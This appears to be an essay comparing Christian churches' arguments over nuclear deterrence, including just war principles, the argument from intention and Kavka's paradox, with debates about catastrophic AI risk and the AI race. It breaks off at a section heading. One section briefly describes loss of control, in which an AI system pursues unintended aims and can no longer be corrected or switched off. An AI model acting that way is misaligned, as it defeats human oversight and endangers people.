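# What the Churches' Debate over Nuclear Deterrence Offers to Arguments about Catastrophic AI Risk

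## Nuclear deterrence, just war rules and the AI race

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Christian churches began arguing about it soon after 1945, because a government that carried out the threat would kill millions of civilians. Some church bodies condemned deterrence outright, some accepted it temporarily and on conditions, and some defended it as a duty of government. Their debate is relevant to artificial intelligence because several companies are building systems that their own leaders have called a possible danger to human survival, and competition makes it hard for any one company to stop.

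### How deterrence works

In its pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops accepted nuclear deterrence on strict conditions. It defined deterrence as dissuading an adversary from attack, often by threatening damage that the adversary would find unacceptable. Suppose a government expects to gain G by attacking, puts the chance of retaliation at p, and would lose L if retaliation came. It has reason to hold back when p × L is larger than G. Nuclear weapons make L enormous, so a fairly small p is enough to deter an attack. But p can fall close to zero if the victim has no weapons left to fire or lacks the will to fire them. This calculation assumes that the government weighs expected gains and losses, and it leaves out accidental launches.

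To avoid being disarmed by a surprise attack, states built second-strike forces, which can survive such an attack and still retaliate. Missiles on submarines are the usual example, since an attacker cannot find all the submarines at once. Once both sides have such forces, neither can save itself by shooting first, a condition strategists named mutual assured destruction. The bishops added that the balance is stable only if both sides refrain from deploying weapons that look suited to a disarming first strike. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them early. Strategists never agreed on how many weapons deterrence takes. *Waiting for Armageddon*, an essay on the theology and ethics of deterrence, reports that some wanted a numerical edge, so that enough weapons would survive and the threat would look more imposing. Others wanted only what retaliation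 required, known as sufficiency, and thought that anything more made everyone less safe.

The will to fire is a harder problem. A leader whose country has been destroyed saves nobody by destroying the attacker's cities, and may provoke another attack. An adversary can foresee this and decide that the threat is a bluff. The doubt grows when a state promises to use its weapons on behalf of an ally (extended deterrence), because it would then be risking its own cities for someone else's. To make their threats believable, governments tell adversaries what weapons they have and something of how they would use them, which earlier generals would have kept secret. The bishops distinguished this "declaratory policy" from "action policy", the actual targeting plans, and noted that American declarations had changed a good deal more than the plans. But the surest way to make people believe a threat is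 to mean it, and a settled will to retaliate if attacked is a conditional intention. The bishops asked, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?", and much of the moral argument is about whether anyone may have such an intention.

The choice of targets also matters. Countervalue targeting aims weapons at cities and populations, while counterforce targeting aims them at military forces such as missile silos, airfields and command posts. Defenders of counterforce said it was more humane, but military targets often sit among civilians. *Waiting for Armageddon* cites a count of sixty such targets in Moscow alone. A missile accurate enough to destroy a silo also makes the other side fear a first strike.

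No first use is a pledge to fire nuclear weapons only in reply to nuclear weapons. In *Editorial Note*, Reinhold Niebuhr (1946), then the best-known Protestant theologian in the United States and not a pacifist, wanted the country to pledge never to use the bomb first and to destroy its stockpile as proof of good faith. NATO declined to make a no-first-use pledge during the Cold War. It expected to use short-range nuclear weapons if it began to lose a conventional war in Europe, and it counted on Soviet uncertainty about this to help prevent such a war.

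### The rules for a just war

Christian thinkers had worked out when force is permissible long before 1945. In the fifth century, Augustine argued that love of neighbour could itself require someone to stop an aggressor from harming the innocent. The just war tradition that grew from this starts with a presumption against war and lists what could override it. Its rules cover both the decision to fight and conduct during the fighting. Four ideas matter most in the nuclear debate.

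Discrimination is the rule that nobody may deliberately attack civilians, whatever the attacker hopes to gain. Allied bombers burned Hamburg and Dresden in the Second World War. A raid that targets a city's population breaks the rule even in a just war, and even if it shortens the war. The American bishops said the rule protects schoolchildren, hospital patients and the average factory worker whose products have no direct military use.

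Proportionality requires that the harm done by a war, or by a single attack, not exceed the good it protects. The same bishops' conference eventually decided that the Vietnam War failed this test because the devastation in Vietnam and the damage to American society had become greater than continuing the war could justify. That judgment depended on how the war was going and might have been different in another year, whereas a judgment under the principle of discrimination does not change with the facts in this way.

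Wars also kill civilians whom nobody targeted, and the just war tradition judges those deaths by the doctrine of double effect. An act with a good effect and a bad one may be permissible if the person acting intends only the good effect, does not use the bad one as a means to it, and seeks a good large enough to outweigh the harm. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory in a city foresees that people living nearby will die, but the raid would succeed just as well if they had all left. If the pilot instead bombs those people to break the city's morale, their deaths are the means to the goal. Bombing the factory may still be wrong if too many neighbours die, and the bishops, who raised this case, gave no figure for how many is too many. A planner can also abuse the doctrine by describing almost any slaughter as a side effect, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called "double think about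 double effect".

Last resort means that a government must exhaust peaceful means before it fights. In a remark printed in TIME's *How About the Bomb*, Edmund Walsh, a Jesuit at Georgetown University, argued in 1950 that President Truman could use the atomic bomb first if Washington had sound reason to believe that an enemy was preparing a surprise attack, since no moral rule obliges a nation to wait for the first blow. Whether such a strike would be a last resort depends on what Washington knows. If the attack is certain and minutes away, no peaceful means are left. If Washington has only a strong suspicion, it can still warn or negotiate, and a mistaken strike would start the war that Walsh hoped to survive.

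### Who speaks for a church

A church statement about nuclear weapons may carry the authority of the whole Catholic hierarchy or only that of the dozen or so people who wrote it. The most authoritative kind in this debate is a constitution of a general council, such as the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), which bishops from all over the world vote on and the pope then proclaims. Paul Ramsey (1966), in *The Vatican Council on Modern War*, admired it because the bishops had tried to say only what the entire church could say and had left specific policy to citizens and statesmen, a reason that surprised some of his fellow Protestants. But the council itself warned readers that the half of the constitution dealing with current problems, including war, contained some material of only temporary value.

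An encyclical is a teaching letter from the pope. A pastoral letter comes from the bishops of a country or a diocese, and its authority can vary from one paragraph to the next. In 1983 the American bishops explained that the principles they restated, such as the immunity of civilians, were binding on everyone. When they applied principles to disputed facts, as in their advice on no first use, they were making a prudential judgment, which Catholics had to take seriously but could in good conscience reject.

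Protestant churches have no pope, and the authority of their statements depends on how each church governs itself. In Lutheran churches, a synod or convention sets the denomination's official position by vote. The Lutheran Church in America voted this way in 1982 for a multilateral, verifiable freeze on nuclear weapons. In other churches, each congregation governs itself, and a statement from a prominent leader or a coordinating agency does not commit the denomination, as the army chaplain Donald Davidson (1983) explains in *Religious Strategists*. A commissioned report has the least authority because it is a panel's advice to the body that appointed it, and that body may adopt the report, change it or set it aside.

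### From Hiroshima to the Second Vatican Council

American Protestants began with commissioned reports. In the Federal Council of Churches' *Atomic Warfare and the Christian Faith* (1946), a committee of theologians called the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki morally indefensible and suggested that American Christians pay for relief work in the two cities as a token of guilt. Niebuhr wrote that most people took the suggestion well, though some thought it wrong to confess guilt to the enemy.

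By 1950 the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and Truman had decided to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. TIME reported that the Federal Council's executive committee could not agree on whether making it was un-Christian. Later that year a sixteen-member commission under Bishop Angus Dun gave a more permissive answer to a related question, concluding that if an enemy used atomic weapons against the United States or its friends, it "could be justifiable" to use them in retaliation. This did not flatly contradict the 1946 report, because the earlier committee was judging a first use. Stewart Meacham, a trade union official and former minister, criticized the Dun report in *The Christian Century* (1951). He thought it absurd to suppose that atomic bombing could hit industry but spare the workers, or that leaders could safely put off the moral decision until the moment arrived. By then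 the Federal Council had handed the report to its successor, the National Council of Churches, which about six months later had still not announced what it would do with it.

Pope John XXIII issued *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth") in April 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and addressed it to all people of good will. *Nuclear Deterrence* (Nebel and Reichberg, 2015) opens its selection of Catholic texts with it. The pope called for an end to the arms race, equal and simultaneous cuts in stockpiles, and an effectively controlled ban on nuclear weapons. He wrote that peace had to rest on mutual trust, not on equality of arms, and that in the atomic age it was contrary to reason to treat war as a way of restoring violated rights. As Ramsey pointed out, he wrote nothing explicit about a purely defensive use of nuclear weapons.

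The council, which met in Rome from 1962 to 1965, went further on one point. In section 80 of *Gaudium et Spes* the bishops declared that any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities, or wide areas with their people, is "a crime against God and man himself". They named no particular weapon, so the condemnation covers the firebombing of a city as much as a hydrogen bomb dropped on one, but not a nuclear strike on a fleet at sea. Ramsey complained that press reports had blurred this distinction and left readers expecting a ban on nuclear weapons as such. By his account, Pius XII and John XXIII had argued mainly from proportionality and from the difference between aggression and defence, but the council put discrimination first, so even a war of defence now had to pass that test.

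The bishops were far more guarded about deterrence itself in section 81. They observed that many people regard it as the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort" for the present, but did not say whether those people are right. Either way, they wrote, the arms race is "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity". It is not a safe way to preserve peace, and it injures the poor, who go without while governments spend on weapons. They urged the world to use the "interlude granted us from above" to disarm by agreement, at an equal pace and with workable safeguards, and to set up a public authority able to guarantee security for all. In section 82 they told ordinary people not to leave this work to governments, since officials depend heavily on public opinion.

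This reticence came out of a dispute over the draft. According to Ramsey, an early version described possessing the weapons as perhaps the last road to peace still open, and the drafters cut that description. Eleven prelates, led by Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, tried and failed to get a plain statement that deterrence reduces the danger of war. Others wanted the council to withhold any approval. Ramsey concluded that deterrence remained barely permissible and that a Christian could still take responsibility for it. But he was a leading defender of deterrence, and he inferred this permission partly from what the council left unsaid. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church* says that the council stated the paradox clearly and chose not to discuss it further, which fits the wording better. The church's later summary of its doctrine, in the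 USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, goes further than the council, saying that deterrence "gives rise to strong moral reservations", but still does not prohibit it. After 1965, Catholics were therefore left unsure whether a state may threaten to destroy a city, though they knew that no state may actually do so.

### Catastrophic AI risk and the AI race

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes death or disempowerment on a very large scale. This could happen through misuse, as when someone uses a capable model to help make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. It could also happen through loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Researchers disagree widely about how likely either is. Unusually, the people giving this warning include those building the technology. In 2023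 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. All three organisations were frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models, and they remain so in late 2026.

The AI race is the competition among AI companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first. A company that holds a model back for another three months of testing bears the loss of customers and investment alone, while a rival that skips the testing puts everyone at risk. Each company therefore feels pressure to take less care than it would without rivals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". People compare AI to the bomb partly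 because the developers did so themselves in 2023, and partly because the reasoning sounds familiar: the technology is dangerous, a rival may get it first, and stopping alone looks more dangerous than going on. Religious leaders have also made the comparison, among them Pope Leo XIV in 2026, the year of his *Magnifica Humanitas*.

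## The case that threatening mass killing is always wrong

The Second Vatican Council condemned the destruction of whole cities but left open whether a government may threaten it. Some Christians thought anyone who accepted the condemnation had to reject the threat too. Catholic philosophers usually based this argument on what a person must intend to deter an enemy. Protestant church bodies relied more on the results of several decades of deterrence and on the faith people had come to place in it.

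### The argument from intention

The argument runs as follows:

1. It is always wrong to kill innocent people deliberately.
2. If it is wrong to do something, it is also wrong to intend to do it, even on a condition that may never come about.
3. Nuclear deterrence works only if someone really intends to kill innocent people should it fail.
4. Nuclear deterrence is therefore wrong, even if it succeeds and nobody ever fires a weapon.

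Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at Oxford, was the best-known defender of the rule against killing the innocent. She opposed the university's award of an honorary degree to Truman in 1956 because he had ordered the atomic bombing of two cities, and she explained why in a privately printed pamphlet, *Mr. Truman’s Degree* (1956). In *War and Murder* (1961), her contribution to Walter Stein's collection *Nuclear Weapons: A Catholic Response*, she defined murder as killing innocent people on purpose, whether as an end or as a means. An innocent person in this sense need not be a good one. Soldiers who are attacking unjustly are not innocent, and their opponents may also bomb their supply lines and arms factories. People who grow the enemy's food or make its clothes are innocent, even if the enemy could not keep fighting without them. Anscombe granted that some cases are hard to classify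 but thought that obliterating a city was "not a borderline case". Even if a whole nation were to blame for its government's aggression, Gerald Dworkin pointed out in *Nuclear Intentions*, fallout would harm people in other countries who had no part in it.

Anscombe was not a pacifist, and she thought pacifism had done a good deal of harm. She argued that people who learn that all killing is wicked, and then decide they have to fight anyway, see no reason to stop at any particular limit. She wanted one limit that nobody could argue away, and she needed the doctrine of double effect to defend it. She denied that people are as responsible for what they foresee as for what they choose. If they were, someone who refused to do something wicked to save an innocent person would be a killer too, and could only compare one evil with another. On her view, a government that gives up its nuclear weapons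 and is then conquered has not itself committed the wrongs its conquerors commit.

Her essay is about massacre itself and does not argue that intending it is also wrong. Germain Grisez made that argument in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, a lecture from about 1982, using the example of an armed robber who hopes that showing the gun will be enough but is prepared to shoot. He considered such a person morally a murderer already, because the robber is fully willing to kill and the condition limits only whether he acts on that willingness. Grisez argued that this, together with the council's condemnation of city bombing, means deterrence must be condemned too. The American Catholic bishops had drawn much the same conclusion in 1976, when they wrote that it was wrong to threaten civilian populations as well as to attack them. Seven years later, they accepted deterrence conditionally.

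Grisez objected to what the United States was threatening to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had described retaliation "focused on Soviet values", a technical phrase for people and property as distinct from military forces. Grisez's example of the damage threatened was the killing of twenty million Soviet citizens. He did not object to threats as such. A father may threaten to shoot a kidnapper, since he may shoot one. Nor did Grisez object to every use of a nuclear weapon. He thought using one to destroy an invading fleet might be acceptable.

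A government could answer that it aims only at silos and bases. Grisez replied that the deaths of millions would still be part of the harm that makes the threat effective, so whoever chooses the threat chooses the deaths. But the argument needs an intention to do something wrong, and an officer who fires at silos near Moscow may not be aiming at the city's people, even though the threat probably deters better because they live there. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, gave a better reason to think that aiming only at military targets does not avoid the objection. Most nuclear strikes that spared cities would still do too much harm to be proportionate, or would run a high risk of escalating until they did. Governments also rely on that risk, because the possibility of escalation is what makes a threat of limited use frightening. The argument can therefore also cover threats against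 military targets, but it then depends on disputed estimates of damage and escalation.

Grisez later wrote *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) with John Finnis, a constitutional lawyer, and Joseph Boyle, a philosopher. The book concludes that deterrence is unjustifiable and is aimed at readers who find both sides of the problem compelling. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, the three wrote that common morality requires the West to oppose the Soviets and also "excludes the intent to kill innocents". Because they accepted both requirements, they could not dismiss the Soviet threat as a delusion.

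James Turner Johnson reviewed the book in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance* and found its argument compelling within its framework, but wrong. He thought it conflated two rules. In his view, the immunity of noncombatants developed over time from prudential considerations, whereas the command not to slay the innocent is absolute. Johnson's history may be right, but it weakens Anscombe's version of the argument less. Her case rests on whether bombing a city is murder, not on the customs of war, and someone who agrees that it is murder is unlikely to change their mind on learning how soldiers came to spare civilians.

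### Bluffing, and keeping the weapons without a threat

A president who promises retaliation but has privately resolved never to order it does not intend to murder anyone. The bluff involves some deceit, but McMahan thought it would be absurd to reject a successful bluff for that reason.

But a president cannot fire the weapons alone. Thousands of officers in a long chain of command have to be ready to carry out an order to launch. If they all knew that the order would never come, an adversary would soon know it too. The armed forces must therefore choose people partly for their willingness to obey and train them to fire when told. McMahan concluded that these officers, at least, have the conditional intention, whatever the president has decided. He made the same reply to the suggestion that a leader could put off deciding. A candidate for office also cannot campaign on a promise to bluff,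 so citizens who vote for deterrence are authorizing their leaders to make the threat sincerely.

Grisez accepted that President Reagan and a few advisers might have secretly decided not to retaliate, which he said would be to their personal credit. But the public policy would still be a commitment to kill, and the people sustaining it would share in that commitment. A secret decision also lasts only while the president who made it is in office, and the next president takes command of the same submarines and crews without being bound by it.

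Some defenders of deterrence suggested dropping the threat and keeping the weapons, since an adversary would worry about them anyway. Grisez admitted that such a deterrent was conceivable, but thought the suggestion had come too late for the United States. He argued that Moscow would doubt that the new policy would last and might strike while American forces were unready. That is a guess about Soviet behaviour, and an odd one for Grisez to rely on, given that he refused to let predictions settle the main question. A firmer reply is based on the chain of command. If the crews remain on patrol with target plans and standing orders, they still have the intention. If a government dismisses the crews, discards the plans and puts the warheads into storage, the argument from intention no longer applies, but the government has by then gone most of the way to disarming. An objection to the stored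 warheads would need another basis. Pope Francis did object to them in 2017, when he condemned possession itself.

### Kavka's paradox

The philosopher Gregory Kavka challenged the argument's step from saying an act is wrong to saying that intending it is wrong. His case, published in 1978, became the opening chapter of *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. Almost everyone accepts what he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that forming an intention to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. Kavka could see why, since a man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is about as bad as if he had done it, even if the neighbour never insults him again.

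He then described a "special deterrent situation", in which four things are true:

- A defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people.
- The intention would very likely work.
- The stakes are enormous, and a comparison of probable harms strongly favours having the intention.
- If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong.

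As an invented example, suppose that without the intention there is a 20 percent chance of an attack that kills 100 million people, and that with it there is a 1 percent chance of an attack and a reprisal that together kill 300 million. Forming the intention reduces expected deaths from 20 million to 3 million. Kavka concluded that the defender is right to form the intention, even though carrying it out would be wrong, so the principle must have exceptions.

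He explained that intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also changes what the adversary does, and if it succeeds, the occasion to act on it never arises. The defender may have no desire to retaliate, whereas Grisez's robber uses his threat to commit a crime. But a good purpose does not make every threat acceptable. Most people who would let a father threaten to shoot a kidnapper would hesitate to let him threaten to kill the kidnapper's children and mean it.

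Kavka tried to make his conclusion acceptable to people who believe that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. He limited it to cases where the risk of actually committing such an act is small. Whether nuclear deterrence meets that limit depends on how long it lasts, since a steady 1 percent chance of failure each year would add up to about 40 percent over fifty years. Kavka acknowledged that he could not satisfy someone whose absolute prohibitions cover more than outward acts, as Grisez's did. Grisez held that choosing to kill is already evil, because the person who chooses it has closed their will to the good of human life. Kavka therefore does not refute him, but he does show that a government following Grisez's principle might have to leave its people exposed to an attack that it could have prevented without hurting anyone.

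Kavka also argued, in the same chapter, that a rational and morally good person in this situation paradoxically could not form the intention to retaliate, however useful it would be. People who intend something rationally are guided by their reasons for doing it, and this person knows that there are conclusive reasons against retaliating. Making a vow does not change those reasons. A vengeful person could form the intention easily. States get around the problem by dividing the work, so that a scrupulous president can command officers who have fewer doubts. This supports the reply to the bluff, since deterrence then depends on finding and training people to do what the president believes nobody should do.

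Some opponents of deterrence complained that intending to kill the innocent corrupts the people who run the deterrent. McMahan found the complaint bizarre because it treats Reagan and Margaret Thatcher as the victims of their own policy and ignores the people the bombs would kill. He opposed deterrence too, but thought the argument from intention was a poor reason to. If the ban on intending to kill the innocent can have exceptions, defenders of deterrence can call the intention a lesser evil, worth accepting to keep peace and freedom. If it has no exceptions, maintaining a deterrent for decades without firing it is as wrong as incinerating cities, a conclusion McMahan thought hardly anyone could believe.

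The last inference is open to question. Anscombe listed murder and adultery among the things that Christians may never do, and a Christian can accept her list while thinking murder much worse than adultery. McMahan had a stronger argument, based on what opponents of deterrence recommended. If having the intention is always wrong, a government has to give it up immediately. Yet the philosopher Barrie Paskins, who called both sides' deterrents immoral, asked only for deep Western cuts. He compared the West to a man having an affair with a woman who might kill herself if he left abruptly. Grisez, who wrote "Better anything than grave sin," did accept the conclusion. He wanted the United States to dismantle its deterrent immediately, whatever the Soviet Union did, even though he did not doubt that Moscow would then reduce the Western nations to puppets.

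McMahan also warned that a bad intention and a high risk of nuclear war do not always go together. A president who is bluffing, but who keeps missiles on alert that a false alarm could set off, may endanger more people than one who sincerely means to retaliate with weapons that take a week to prepare. The argument from intention condemns only the second president's state of mind, but someone worried mainly about the victims would want to know much more about the risk of a false alarm.

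### The Methodist bishops and the idol of security

In April 1986 the bishops of the United Methodist Church adopted a pastoral letter, *In Defense of Creation*, together with a much longer study document. They had spent more than a year taking testimony from military experts, scientific experts and theologians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics*, which described a draft from the previous November, one of the project's leaders said the bishops meant the documents to be "pastoral and prophetic words" and were not trying to express a consensus of their church.

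They gave a "clear and unconditioned no" to any use of nuclear weapons. They also wanted churches to stop endorsing deterrence altogether, including as a short-term justification for keeping the weapons, according to Sojourners' *'Evangelists Of Shalom'* (1986), a sympathetic report in a Christian magazine. Their reason for rejecting this interim ethic was mainly historical. Other churches had tolerated deterrence to gain time for disarmament, but the superpowers had used the time to build more weapons. Anyone who had accepted deterrence for the sake of disarmament therefore no longer had that reason to accept it.

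This argument does not need a theory of intention, and people who disagree about Kavka can agree on it. But it depends more on events. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, so by the bishops' test deterrence had become somewhat easier to tolerate. In *Christian Obedience in a Nuclear Age* (1988), the General Assembly of the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) welcomed the treaty but still endorsed the Methodists' judgment, because it feared that people were coming to regard deterrence as a permanent way to stay safe.

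The charge of idolatry concerns the same danger. In the Bible, an idol is something people make and then trust as they should trust only God. The Methodist bishops said that deterrence had been revered for too long as "the unquestioned idol of national security", and that politicians invoked it to disparage dissent and to dismiss other foreign policies. Someone with no religious belief can still recognise the complaint that a policy adopted for safety had become something nobody was allowed to question. But this is a criticism of how people regarded the weapons. It does not by itself establish that owning them is wrong, since a government could keep a few missiles reluctantly while looking hard for a way to do without them.

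The bishops asked for a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, a multilateral and verifiable freeze on making and deploying nuclear weapons, pledges of no first use, and a ban on all weapons in space. They opposed Reagan's planned missile defences, which they called a "dangerous and foolish technical fix" for problems that were essentially political. Their draft had also called for rapid, phased cuts in both arsenals. None of these proposals required the United States to disarm immediately and alone.

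Paul Ramsey, himself a Methodist, answered them in his book *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism* (1988), which has an epilogue by the pacifist theologian Stanley Hauerwas. Political Theology's *On the 25th Anniversary of the United Methodist Bishops’ “In Defense of Creation”* describes it as a powerful critique. As the book's title suggests, Ramsey wanted the bishops to choose one of the two traditions and argue from it. The draft letter was certainly open to this complaint, because in it the bishops declared that nuclear weapons had made just war theory obsolete and then condemned nuclear war for violating discrimination and proportionality, which are just war rules. A pacifist can reject every use of nuclear weapons unconditionally without those rules, but anyone who applies them has to consider each kind of attack, including a strike on warships far out at sea, and may find one that is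 permissible. The bishops could have replied that any nuclear strike is likely to grow into a general war, but their unconditional rejection would then be only as well supported as that prediction.

Other church bodies condemned deterrence without asking their governments to abandon it immediately. At its 1983 assembly in Vancouver, the World Council of Churches, which brings together Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, declared that producing, deploying or using nuclear weapons was a crime against humanity. It wanted churches to press governments for an international agreement outlawing both possession and use. In its *General Synod pronouncement and proposal for action* (1985), the United Church of Christ rejected any use of weapons of mass destruction, any threat to use them, and any doctrine of deterrence based mainly on them. But it also rejected full-scale unilateral disarmament,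 and instead asked all nations to stop making nuclear weapons and start dismantling them while they negotiated a ban. The Presbyterians were also reluctant to call for unilateral disarmament, because they said a sudden, one-sided change in a stable relationship could be dangerous.

That worry is sensible, but it relies on the likely consequences of disarming, which Grisez would not accept as a reason. These churches in effect treated deterrence as a wrong that a country has to end carefully. In practice, they asked for much the same things as the Catholic bishops, who had accepted deterrence on conditions.

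### *The Church and the Bomb*

In Britain the question was more concrete, because the country could give up its own nuclear weapons and remain in an alliance that still had them. The Church of England's Board for Social Responsibility appointed a working party under John Austin Baker, later Bishop of Salisbury. In *The Church and the Bomb* (1982), the group concluded that just war principles forbid the use of nuclear weapons. It recommended that Britain renounce its independent deterrent and then phase out its other forms of reliance on nuclear weapons, eventually including American air and submarine bases.

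The working party applied the rule of discrimination strictly. If an army fired short-range nuclear weapons on a European battlefield, it would kill large numbers of civilians living nearby. The group considered those deaths part of what one aims at in choosing to fight with such a weapon, not incidental to it. McMahan noted the obvious reply that the army would do just as well if the civilians were somehow gone. It is easier here to defend the claim that the attack would be disproportionate than the claim that it would be murder.

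The government criticised the report before the Church had debated it. In answer to a parliamentary question in October 1982, the defence minister Peter Blaker said that the proposals would undermine deterrence, endanger a peace that had lasted 37 years, and give the Soviet Union less reason to negotiate (Hansard, 1982). Catholic bishops in Britain, however, were also uneasy about deterrence. In a note of January 1983, the British official Goodall (1983) reported that they had asked whether it could ever be right to intend a monstrous act, however desirable the objective.

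The General Synod, the Church of England's governing body, debated the report on 10 February 1983. Robert Runcie, the Archbishop of Canterbury, opposed the unilateral proposal, warning that it would undermine peace talks and have a "traumatic effect" on NATO (Christian Science Monitor, *Church of England rejects unilateral A-disarmament*, 1983). The Synod overwhelmingly rejected the proposal, then passed a different motion, which Hugh Montefiore, the Bishop of Birmingham, had amended. According to the Church's later account, *The Ethics of Nuclear Weapons* (2018), the Synod said that the Church's task was to raise moral questions, not to settle the country's defence strategy. It recognised the government's duty to maintain forces that could deter aggression and resist nuclear blackmail, as long as they were "unmistakably defensive". But it declared that even a small first use of nuclear weapons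 could never be morally justified, because of the high risk of full-scale nuclear war.

The Synod asked every country to renounce first use publicly, and the British government to work with its allies to cut nuclear arsenals and make NATO less dependent on them. Renouncing first use was a bigger demand than it may sound, because NATO relied on the threat of it. The Synod did not say what should replace that threat.

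Baker replied to his critics that spring in *Theology and Nuclear Weapons* (1983). He counted at most 8.5 percent of the words spoken in the debate as being about theology or Christian ethics. He was particularly annoyed by Graham Leonard, the Bishop of London, who had complained that the working party never considered how just war principles might be restated for modern weapons. Baker said that restating them was easy: a just war exists to stop a great evil, stopping it takes force equal to the aggressor's, and so a defender may use any weapon that the aggressor is willing to use. He pointed out that this leaves nothing of the old rules about methods. He thought that nuclear weapons did pose new dangers, lasting damage to the environment and genetic harm to later generations, but that these were a reason for tighter limits. He cited the ancient crime of poisoning wells as a precedent.

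His practical advice was milder than his argument. He wanted a comprehensive test ban and large independent cuts by the Western alliance, down to "a minimum but sufficient deterrent". He observed that if Britain's small force was supposed to be enough to hold back the Soviet Union, NATO could hardly need its enormous one. The example was awkward because he chaired a group that wanted Britain to give up its force. Keeping a minimum deterrent also meant accepting, for the time being, a Western threat to retaliate.

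The Synod moved closer to the working party's view without adopting it. In 2007 it voted 165 to 149 that the proposed upgrade of Trident, Britain's submarine-based missile system, was contrary to the spirit of the country's legal obligations and to the ethical principles behind them. In July 2018 it urged the government to respond positively to the new United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons and to explain how it would meet its existing duty to disarm. That motion passed by 260 votes to 26, with 21 abstentions, according to Christian Today's *Why the CofE's General Synod made the right call on nuclear arms*. Stephen Cottrell, then Bishop of Chelmsford, told members that the motion was not a "binary choice" between disarming alone and disarming together (Church of England 2018).

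## The American Catholic bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence

The American Catholic bishops spent two and a half years and three drafts on *The Challenge of Peace*, which they adopted on 3 May 1983, whereas the Church of England's Synod voted on the bomb after a single day's debate. The bishops decided that a government may keep a nuclear deterrent for the time being, provided that it keeps no more than it needs and works to make the weapons unnecessary. They tried to hold both that nobody may intend to kill the innocent and that the United States need not dismantle its deterrent at once, two views that Grisez thought incompatible.

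### Three drafts and a vote

The bishops decided to write about war and peace at their general meeting in November 1980. Détente had collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate had failed to ratify the SALT II arms treaty, and Reagan had won the presidency on a promise to build up American nuclear forces. Archbishop John Roach, the conference's president, appointed a five-bishop drafting committee chaired by Joseph Bernardin, then Archbishop of Cincinnati. According to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*, Roach deliberately chose people who disagreed. Thomas Gumbleton headed Pax Christi, a Catholic movement with strong pacifist leanings, while John O'Connor ran the church's ministry to the armed forces. The other two members were moderates.

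Between July 1981 and July 1982 the committee held fourteen meetings. It heard two former defence secretaries, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, along with arms negotiators, moral theologians including Paul Ramsey, and Gene Sharp, a scholar of non-violent resistance. The bishops also consulted people who had devoted their lives to protesting against American nuclear strategy, and met members of the Reagan administration, including the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Phyllis Zagano, who taught communications at Fordham University, counted seven former officials among the witnesses and only four serving ones. She suspected, in Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric*, that the committee had believed only the former officials when it concluded that a nuclear war would escape control. Her complaint has some force because the serving officials were the ones with access to the current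 war plans, though they also had a policy to defend.

Bernardin sent the first draft to the American bishops on 16 June 1982, with copies for the Vatican and several foreign bishops' conferences. White House staff filed the draft and his covering letter under *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, among papers now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. "Active measures" meant Soviet covert influence operations. The draft set out "at most a marginally justifiable deterrent policy" and found parts of the existing policy inconsistent with it. Clare Boothe Luce, a former ambassador and a Catholic, asked William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, for his opinion of the draft. Clark's staff prepared a reply for him objecting that the bishops had misunderstood American targeting and had not mentioned any of Reagan's proposals for arms reductions.

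Nearly three hundred bishops debated the second draft for four days in Washington that November. The committee called deterrence a "sinful situation" because it was wrong to threaten or intend a strategic nuclear attack on civilians, but it was still willing to tolerate deterrence. Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982) reported that Archbishop Hannan, who had tried to change the council's text on deterrence in 1965, wanted his colleagues to scrap the draft and issue statements by John Paul II instead. He complained that they had questioned the morality of American weapons while ignoring people enslaved by communism. Clark sent the meeting a seven-page letter about the draft's "fundamental misreadings of American policies".

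In January 1983 the American bishops discussed the draft at the Vatican with representatives of European bishops' conferences. The pope recommended that the drafters separate authoritative church teaching from its practical application, and they did so at several points in the final text. *America*, a Catholic weekly, expected readers used to more dogmatic guidance to find this puzzling at first, and in its editorial on the finished letter, it said the letter appealed to "a mature Catholic conscience".

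Some revisions changed only a word. In the second draft, the bishops reported advice that commanders in battle "would not be able to exercise strict control" over nuclear weapons. In the final letter, this became "probably would not be able". In the third draft, released in April, the bishops asked governments to "curb" new nuclear weapons instead of halting them. They changed the word back to "halt" when they met in Chicago to vote, which dispelled the impression that they had given in to the administration. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms* credits Reagan's officials with two other changes. The bishops acknowledged the administration's interest in arms control and recorded its opposition to targeting civilian populations. They adopted the final letter by 238 votes to 9.

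The Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick noted in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Problem of Intention* that the earlier drafts of the bishops' letter had discussed whether a conditional intention to do wrong is itself wrong, but that the final letter accepted deterrence without discussing the question.

### Krol's toleration and John Paul II's acceptance

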